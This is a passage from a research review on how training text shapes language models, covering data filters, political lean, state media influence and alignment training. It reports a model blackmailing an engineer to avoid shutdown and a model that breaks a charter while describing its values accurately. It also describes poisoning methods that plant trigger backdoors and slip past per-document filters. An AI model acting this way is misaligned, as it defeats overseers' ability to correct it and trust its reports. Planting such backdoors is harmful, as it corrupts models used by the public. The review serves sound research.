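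They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

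One hundred planted documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, and the extra text still did not protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of that model's training set.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data in two further experiments. In one, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they poisoned the post-training of Llama 3.1 8B so that it would comply with harmful requests it normally refused. Increasing the number of clean examples in this second experiment from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

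This is compatible with the finding that large models cope well with random junk. A trigger makes poisoned text easy to recognise, so a model can learn to treat it separately, as it does with junk, and that separate treatment is what the attacker wants. Clean text also provides little evidence about what should follow a phrase that almost nobody else uses. By the same logic, planting a false claim about a well-known subject should be harder, because it would have to compete with many accurate pages. Souly and colleagues did not test that case.

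They also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. Earlier evidence on this is mixed, and in their own language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and one more useful to an attacker might take more documents. The team put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past quality filters that discard most of the web. But those filters were not designed to detect poison, and a well-written page could pass them.

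### When clean text makes poison stronger

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean text does little to weaken a backdoor, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean text makes a backdoor appear. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models, which means they trained them further on a smaller dataset.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, still answered in English. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

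Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can link German to either one, and it tends to link it to the task. That link has no effect in an ordinary conversation, which involves no number lists. The clean lists contain the same task without the hidden influence of German, so only the name distinguishes the poisoned lists. Consistent with this explanation, replacing all the clean lists with unrelated instructions removed the effect, as did removing the names.

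The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a prompt that invited the cheating. After training on this data alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions when that prompt was present, compared with 4.3 percent before training. Mixing in clean answers to similar tasks raised the figure to 15.7 percent. The rate hardly changed under a normal prompt.

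Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and they constructed the poisoned data themselves, so it is unclear how often this would happen by accident or in a large training run. But their result shows how a filter that judges documents one at a time could miss the problem. A search for German words would not flag the lists of numbers, and a trial run on the poisoned portion alone would reveal nothing wrong. To catch the problem, a developer would have to test the model trained on the full mixture, with the right name in the prompt.

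## Whose writing the filters keep and remove

The filters that clean ordinary web text remove some people's writing more often than other people's, usually without anyone intending it. This happens because each filter applies a standard of good writing. A quality classifier favours pages that resemble its reference texts, a word list excludes text that contains certain words in any context, and a language detector's results depend on the samples of English used to train it.

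### The word list behind C4

Google built C4, the web dataset for its T5 models, from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. One filter deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list's makers wrote it to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Users lose little when suggestions leave out "sex", but deleting every page that contains the word removes a lot of medical advice.

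In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. The team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary and found that only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", the team judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, so most of the sample was the kind of page the list was meant to remove.

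The team also used a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to estimate which variety of English each page used. The list removed 42 percent of the pages classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned.

Those figures depend on a rather unreliable model. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages that the same model had classified as that dialect. Even among pages classified with at least 90 percent confidence, the readers found identifiable features of the dialect in only 23 percent. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The 42 percent removal rate therefore partly reflects the removal of spam. The direction of the effect is probably right, because a separate detector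 of grammatical features, such as "he be driving", found every feature less often after the list was applied.

### What a second filter changes

A charity for gay teenagers might publish a page on how to report bullying that quotes a slur pupils are likely to hear. A forum thread might use the same slur against a pupil. A rule like C4's deletes both pages because they contain a listed word, but it keeps a page that uses no listed word and says gay people should not exist.

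A second-stage classifier can separate the first two pages. The keyword rule then only selects candidates, as in one version of O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, and the classifier scores each one for abuse. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen to 1,200 pages.

| Type of page | Pages | Removed by the rule alone | Removed by the rule and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse with the slur | 500 | 500 | 450 |
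| Harmless, with the slur, in mainstream English | 400 | 400 | 20 |
| Harmless, with the slur, in African American English | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Abuse without the slur | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier keeps 450 of the 500 harmless pages and lets in 50 abusive ones. Its error rate on harmless pages is 10 percent overall, but 5 percent for those in mainstream English and 30 percent for those in African American English. A developer who checked only the average would miss the difference. The difference in this example is invented, but Deas and colleagues found toxicity filters among the filters that were less favourable to African American English than to mainstream English.

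Abuse without the slur gets past both versions because it never reaches the classifier. The developer could run the classifier on every page, but its mistakes would then affect far more harmless pages.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality classifier to prefer pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. In an open copy of the collection of Reddit-linked pages, 1 percent of the websites supply 75 percent of the documents, and British and American news outlets are the largest sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description to test whose writing it favours. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. These articles suit the test because the student writers are similar in age, write in the same genre and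 live in known places.

For 968 of the schools, the team compared the average score with census and school data. Scores were higher in urban areas, in places with more graduates and costlier homes, and at larger schools. Each effect was modest. For instance, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one point on a 100-point scale.

The effects can be larger in combination. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, where 60 percent of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $600,000, and an otherwise similar school is in an entirely rural county, where the figures are 20 percent and $150,000. The fitted model puts the first school about 11 points higher, with 7 points from location and about 2 each from education and home values. But all the factors in the model explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools, so an individual school could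 easily differ from this pattern.

Subject matter had a much stronger effect. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and articles using "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than others. The comparison of schools did not adjust for subject, so some of the gap may reflect what students in different places write about. A filter using these scores would still keep less of the rural students' work.

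The higher scores did not reflect greater accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues also scored about 17,600 news articles and found no significant difference in scores between outlets that fact-checkers rate reliable and those they rate unreliable.

### Region, language and dialect

School newspapers are a narrow sample from one country. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) ran ten filters on a sample page from each of 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The quality classifiers behaved much like subject filters. With a GPT-3-style classifier, deleting the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth retained 38 percent of news correspondents' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower.

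Language detectors gave English pages from Asia lower scores than English pages from other regions. CLD2, a widely used detector, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed a basic check for English. Some of these pages contained names of people, places or products that the detectors mistook for another language. Others did use two languages, such as English with a Chinese translation beside it. Asian pages still scored lowest on all four detectors after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for subject and length.

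Some expected disadvantages did not appear. The filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, although the team had expected organisations' pages to look more professional. The team also found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output.

More recently, Deas and colleagues estimated the share of African American English in 12 current open training sets, using the same imperfect model that Dodge and colleagues used. The share was about 0.03 percent in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, so the educational filter seems to have cut it about thirtyfold. In a separate test of 16 filters, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English.

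Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, so a formal reference text does not always produce the expected bias. Most of the filters also scored transcripts of everyday African American speech higher than tweets or song lyrics. Few such transcripts are online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

Current classifiers also treat subjects differently. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, whose rewriting experiment showed a preference for Wikipedia's style, found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives science pages some of its highest scores. Its designers intended this, but people who write about other subjects, or less formally, will contribute less of the filtered text.

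### Filters meant to reduce harm

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested how filters aimed at hateful or sexual text affect text about the groups that such material targets. They surveyed 55 technical reports, picked seven filters they could reproduce, and applied them to five samples of about 103,000 Common Crawl documents each. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed, using Wikidata, an open database, to find each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

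| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier from Ai2's Dolma dataset | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters worsen the underrepresentation of women. Part of the gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. Removing those mentions may be reasonable, but it also changes what a model can learn about women.

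The quality classifiers had the opposite effect and removed far more text. Women accounted for 21.5 percent of all mentions before filtering. By the table's figures, the word list would lower that to 21.2 percent, while the Reddit-based classifier would raise it to 24.7 percent. A developer who used both could easily end up with data in which women account for a larger share of mentions than they do on the web. However, the study covers only people with entries in Wikidata, so it provides little evidence about how filters treat text about ordinary women.

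Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia-based classifier removed 15 percent of the text but kept over 90 percent of the sentences that the harm filters flagged.

A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at mentions of groups as well as named people. It reports that C4's word list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people, against 48.5 percent for cisgender people. Those rates are high because the team calculated them only on sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. They show which groups the word list catches more often than the other filters do, but they do not measure the chance that an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is filtered out.

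The team also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters had flagged, but the team had chosen many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the filters' error rate on ordinary text is probably lower.

None of these audits measured removal by political viewpoint. Gururangan and colleagues found higher scores for school newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties, but those counties also tend to be more urban. Stranisci and colleagues leave political belief to future work. They do quote one sentence accusing Democrats of using asylum to bring in voters, and all four filters kept it, but a single example doesn't show how the filters treat political views in general.

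### Which benchmarks, and who is harmed

Developers can defend their filters by pointing to test scores, which are higher for models trained on filtered text in small and medium training runs. Mohri and colleagues found, however, that this advantage can disappear when larger models train for longer. Deas and colleagues point out that common tests draw on video captions and academic exams, which are unlikely to include African American English. A filter that removed every page in that dialect might therefore leave the scores unchanged.

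Tests of factual knowledge have similar gaps. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined SimpleQA, a set of about 4,300 short factual questions, and found that 8.4 percent referred to the Global South. More than a third of those questions were about Colombia, mostly the founding dates of its towns, and without the Colombian questions the share was 5.4 percent. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) compared web text with cultural benchmarks by region and subject. It found some web text for every combination but no benchmark for 21 percent of them, so developers have no ready-made way to notice a loss in those areas.

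Filtering out much of a group's writing does not necessarily make a model worse for that group, since the model may learn enough from what remains. Dodge and colleagues state that removing such text will make models perform poorly for minorities, but they did not test this. None of the audits included training a model on the text that the filters kept.

The closest recent test, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026), found little harm. It extended two English classifiers to about 100 other languages by scoring machine translations, then trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on English and 20 other languages. On a test of regional knowledge, models trained on the top-scoring tenth of pages got 29.1 and 29.4 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for a model trained on data that had passed only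 rule-based filters.

At 8 billion parameters, the team compared models trained on text filtered by different classifiers, using a test of cultural knowledge. Models scored 61.6 percent when the classifier had been trained on scores for text in many languages, and 59.3 percent when it had been trained only on English. This is weak evidence that filtering by an English standard can hurt performance elsewhere. But the filtered text made up less than one percent of those models' training data, and no model trained on unfiltered text took the cultural test for comparison.

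Evidence of harm comes from related kinds of models and training. *FineVision* (2025) cites a study of models that match images with text. Keeping only English captions in the training data raised scores on Western-centred tests but weakened cultural understanding and performance for poorer groups. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment that made language models less toxic after pretraining, for example by training them further on non-toxic text, without changing the pretraining data. The models' predictions worsened more for African American English than for White-aligned English.

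This evidence therefore does not test whether pretraining filters harm users who write in the affected dialects. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on C4 filtered with and without the word list, then measure how well each handles questions from those users. Dodge and colleagues have published both versions of the dataset.

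## How training text shifts a model's political and moral positions

Large commercial chatbots tend to give left-of-centre answers to political questions, while smaller open models are less consistent. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier studies showing this pattern in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, and add that nobody had yet measured how much political text the models learn from. Many people attribute the lean to the training text, which is plausible, but post-training could produce the same answers. To find out, researchers have to change the text and retrain the model, and experiments of that kind have mostly covered the Chinese government and the conduct of AI systems.

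### Political opinions in open training sets

Ceron and colleagues took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out collections of code and maths. They used two mid-sized language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one model's label taking precedence when the two labels differed.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
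|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set, and the imbalance is greatest in the post-training data, which contains less political content overall. Many documents on both sides cover the same subjects, such as the federal government and relations with China, but the left-leaning ones deal more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones with markets, taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

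The labels contain many errors. On 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, the classifier caught 59 percent of the left-leaning ones and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so it may well undercount the left. Its left-leaning labels were correct 83 percent of the time and its right-leaning labels 80 percent of the time. Those rates may not hold on the web, where neutral pages are far more common. The classifier gave 14 percent of the neutral news articles a political label. Its error rate on neutral web pages must be lower, since only 6 percent of the Dolma 3 documents got a political label, but mislabeling even 2 percent of neutral pages would make about a third of those labels wrong. A cruder check that did not use the classifier showed the same imbalance. In the three datasets that record web addresses, left-leaning news outlets supplied more articles than right-leaning ones.

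Left and right are broad categories, so the team also looked at eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. A further classifier judged whether each political document supported or opposed a given policy. If s documents support it and o oppose it, the dataset's stance is

$$S = \frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

If 300 documents favoured stricter migration rules and 700 opposed them, the stance would be −0.4. On 200 documents that two people had labelled by hand, the classifier averaged 77 percent precision and 88 percent recall. The two people agreed only moderately, so some of the error probably comes from ambiguous documents.

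To measure the models' stances, the team gave them 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, varying the wording and repeating each question to collect 2,160 answers per statement. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the correlation between the model's stances and those in the data averaged 0.88. That is high, but each correlation is based on eight points, one per issue, and five of the seven pairings involve versions of Olmo 3. For Falcon 2, the 95 percent interval is 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

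The stances expressed in the four pretraining and midtraining datasets correlate at 0.96 on average, although their makers used different sources and filters. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues regard as the least curated, lean the same way as the two Olmo 3 sets on foreign policy and free-market economics, but not equally strongly. They also have slightly higher ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning content. The similarity of the four datasets suggests that ordinary quality filtering does not have a large political effect. However, all four had been through some curation, so the comparison does not show how any of them differs from the raw web.

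This similarity also weakens the case that each model got its opinions from its own data. Falcon 2's stances correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.88. If another dataset's stances correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.96, Falcon 2's correlation with that dataset must lie between 0.71 and 0.98, even if Falcon 2 was never trained on it. A high correlation is therefore to be expected whether a model picked up views particular to its own training set or views common on the English-speaking web. Ceron and colleagues accept that their result does not establish cause.

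### State media in Chinese training text

If filters mostly preserve the balance of opinion in the source text, then anyone who can change that balance across a whole language can influence the models trained on it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) traces how this happens in the case of the Chinese government. The process resembles data poisoning, except that it can happen without anyone intending to affect a model.

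Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 percent, while the share for documents about football or the weather was near the average.

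Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text. Deduplication might remove more, because many newspapers print the same script with small changes.

The team also looked for traces of the text in commercial models. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web, so the state media phrases were probably in their training data.

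To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. Each version then got ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the training had no effect. The other two kinds of text also raised the share of more favourable answers, but by less.

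Answers to the question of whether China is an autocracy show how large the change could be. The original model answered yes, and so did the version trained on 64,000 random web pages. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles described the system as a hybrid. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country.

The 80 percent figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, so a slight change counts as much as a reversal. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect on a commercial model, because Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text to offset the new articles, which were added at the very end of pretraining. Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they say they cannot know how closely either experiment matches what companies do.

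Training on the scripted articles affected answers in Chinese most, followed by answers in languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese. If the same thing has happened in commercial models, they should answer more favourably to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in both languages, with each pair translated into the same language and unlabelled. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, they picked it about half the time. With a language model as judge, the figure ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

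People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, which could explain a gap between the languages even without government scripts. To test whether control of the press matters, the team studied 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, the models' answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than their answers in English did. Where it was freest, the answers differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable. Using Chinese or Spanish instead of English as the comparison language did not change the result.

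This is still a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways, including how much text they put online. Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive and each has other possible explanations, but that influence through training data fits all of them best. It's hard to think of another single explanation for both the Llama experiment and the pattern across countries. The size of the effect in current commercial models is unknown. On the project's website, Waight and colleagues repeat the memorisation test and the language comparisons with newer models.

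### Adding text about well-behaved AI

No one in the Chinese case chose the text for its effect on a model. *Alignment Pretraining* tested what happens when a developer does, using text about how AI systems behave. The theory was that a model trained on stories of treacherous machines will predict that an AI acts treacherously, and will then act that way itself.

The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and changed only the text about AI. For one version, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they kept all the text and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other. Each test described a situation and offered two actions. In one test, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table gives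 the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1 percent of chosen text had a much larger effect than removing the 9 percent of pretraining text that the filter flagged. The researchers suggest that the filtered model was trained on hardly any examples of an AI in a difficult situation, while many of the added documents described an AI considering the bad option, rejecting it and explaining why.

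The drop from 45 to 9 percent should be interpreted with caution, because the researchers wrote the synthetic documents around the article questions, with about 2,800 examples of good behavior for each question. They wrote none for the textbook questions, where the improvement was similarly large. But Claude Opus 4.5 generated both sets of questions from writing about AI safety, and both use the same two-choice format, so even the textbook questions are fairly close to the training text.

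Much of the difference remained after post-training, which used the same example conversations and preference pairs for all the models. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the unfiltered one, which does not follow from the theory. The researchers mention that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training, as in the experiments with text from 4chan. Training on the added documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

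OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same idea on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The team trained it on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents from the same synthetic set, and then trained it with rewards on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On more realistic conversations, models trained on good and bad documents mostly had similar results, and both did as well as or better than models trained without the documents. When the models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

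One explanation OpenAI offers is that documents of either kind make the model more aware of alignment as a topic, which later training can build on. If so, the subject of the added text matters more than what it recommends. The result is preliminary, and the team added the documents only after ordinary pretraining, but it is a good reason not to read the first study's figures as a general improvement in a model's morals.

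### Documents that state intended values

Another approach is to write down the values a model should have and train it on text that explains them. Anthropic does this with what it calls a constitution, a long public description of how its Claude models should think and behave. Anthropic says the document is a crucial part of training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turns the constitution into training text. The researchers had language models write documents about the constitution in many styles, along with fictional stories of AI characters who act as it recommends. They trained the model on this text before post-training, then tested whether it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories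 were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

This looks more encouraging than OpenAI's result, but the two experiments differ. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and gave reasons for its behaviour, and Anthropic's later training rewarded harmlessness, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. The tests also overlap less than they seem to, since blackmail was one of the few realistic tests on which OpenAI's good documents did clearly better than its bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues worked on real products, and report that every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards has been trained with techniques of this kind.

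In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether the timing of such text matters. They wrote a constitution and had a language model comment on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents in the first person, as an assistant that holds the constitution's values. The comments averaged 53 tokens, so together they added only about half a percent to the training text. The researchers trained one model with 3 billion parameters on the comments throughout pretraining, and another on the same comments only in midtraining.

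The early version followed the constitution better. In moral dilemmas that its training had not covered, it put truthfulness and justice first, while the version trained on the comments late and the models never trained on them put learning and creativity first. On dilemmas with a risky option, the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one. Midtraining alone was enough for resistance to users who try to trick a model into harmful answers. All these gains depended on post-training conversations in which the assistant expressed the same values, and they shrank when the team used ordinary answers instead.

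In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, timing made little difference after post-training. The misaligned share was 13.2 percent when the good documents appeared throughout training and 15.2 percent when they appeared only at the very end. This may be because its documents described situations close to the test questions, while Minder and colleagues used dilemmas further from anything in training. If so, late text might be enough for familiar situations but not to change a model's priorities more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues' results do not fit this explanation neatly, since they also added their documents late but saw better behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

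Most people would agree that an AI should not blackmail anyone, but the methods that teach a model this can also teach it values that people disagree about much more. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), on teaching models consideration for animals, warns that techniques for instilling desirable values can instil undesirable ones just as well.

### What post-training overrides and what it leaves

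In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how little it can take to undo such work. They invented a shipping office in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter that shares the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then gave it 8,192 example assignments in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice was later no longer the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

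The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen in violation of the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. But in conversation, it described the charter accurately and claimed to prefer following rules to making money about as often as before. Someone who asked this model about its values would get the wrong idea of how it acts.

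The charter text also had a limited effect on rules that the later examples left out. In one version of the experiment, all the examples followed the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. Training on the charter text raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in the large model, and from 26 to 37 percent in a model with 27 billion parameters. These experiments use an artificial task, mostly with a single training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues say companies may have better methods. But small inconsistencies in post-training data must be common, and the experiment suggests they can matter more than a large body of earlier text.

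Post-training can weaken a value a model learned earlier, even when the new data never contradicts it. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. The model scored 60.2 percent on a test of moral consideration for animals. Its score fell to 35.7 percent after further training on general helpful answers, but rose to 65.2 percent when the further training used programming problems instead. The main comparison uses only 30 questions. The study has no model trained without the animal texts, so some of the drop may come from a general decline in moral reasoning. The version trained on helpful answers also did much worse than the one trained on code on a broader test of moral reasoning in English.

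The best evidence on how post-training affects political positions comes from Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. They trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on example conversations and checked their answers to 550 questions on 11 topics during training. Two popular datasets had different effects on a small Llama model. Training on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers, hardly changed that probability but made the model more likely to support immigration, by 0.15.

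The training examples leaned the same way. Among those related to the test questions, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. Neither set was built to teach political views, so a developer could easily pick one for its effect on helpfulness and change the model's politics without noticing. Much of the change came early. Training on WildChat brought neutral answers roughly to their peak within the first tenth of training.

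Training on preference pairs usually shifted the model's positions less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in two widely used sets tended to differ more in style than in opinion, so training on them caused mostly small shifts, though one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. When the team wrote pairs whose answers took opposite sides, the results depended on the algorithm. DPO, which trains directly on the pairs, raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. PPO, which penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, hardly changed the model's positions.

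Rewards can have wider effects when developers use them to train values. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding traits such as honesty in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of alignment tests, including in areas the training had not covered.

The experiments suggest that pretraining supplies a model's default positions, and that post-training replaces them mainly on subjects its examples address. Kutasov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own products. They think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail largely because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when it had to act by itself, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. Training the model on tens of millions of tokens of good behaviour in similar situations reduced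 the rate of misaligned actions only from 22 to 15 percent, but training it on better answers that included the ethical reasons for the behaviour reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

Olmo 3 is the only model in Ceron and colleagues' study that outsiders can follow from one training stage to the next. Its base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on all eight political issues, though on two of them the lean was not statistically significant. The later versions took clearer positions, which is consistent with the stronger slant of the post-training data. But base models follow instructions poorly and answer the same question inconsistently, which pulls their measured stance towards zero, so some of the apparent shift may come from the model learning to answer the question.

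## The argument that hidden curation embeds contested values

Elon Musk, the Trump administration and many of their critics disagree about which values chatbots promote, but they share a worry that whoever trains a model can build a political position into it. When the worry concerns hidden choices of training text, the full argument has five steps:

1. The text a model learns from affects the positions it takes.
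2. Developers can't avoid choosing that text.
3. Users can't work out the choice from the model's answers.
4. A few developers' models answer questions for a very large number of people.
5. A developer, or a government with power over one, can therefore shape public opinion without having to answer for it.

Most people who make the argument give only part of it. In *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*, a blogger writing about Musk's chatbot goes almost straight to the conclusion, warning that the people who control how AI is trained and how it responds "will control our prevailing narratives". President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), starts instead with "ideological biases or social agendas" in models that Americans use to learn and get information. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding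 Alignment*, focuses on secrecy, arguing that the choice of objectives and data does more to determine a model's values than the training algorithm does, and that companies often describe those choices vaguely or not at all.

There is good evidence that training text affects the positions small open models take, but nobody outside the companies knows how large the effect is in commercial models. Developers can't avoid choosing what to include, since even keeping everything is a choice. That shows somebody is responsible for the result, but not that they had a political motive. The share of political text in Ai2's training data, for example, resulted from a calculation about test scores.

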